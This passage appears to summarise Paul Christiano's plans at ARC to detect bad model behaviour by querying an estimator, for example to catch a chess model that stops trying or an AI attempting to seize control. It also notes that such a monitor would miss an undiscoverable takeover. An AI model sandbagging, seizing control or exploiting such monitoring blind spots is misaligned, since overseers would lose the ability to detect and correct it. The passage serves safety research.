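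If ARC succeeds, Christiano expects people to query the estimator rather than read π. To detect whether a chess model has stopped trying, we would query the model's chance of winning, and the estimate would fall if it had. To detect an attempt to seize control, we might query how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong. He acknowledges that this query would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover.

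Christiano plans to spend his first six months mainly on this research, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. He is prepared to give up on any method that needs resources that grow faster than those needed for training.
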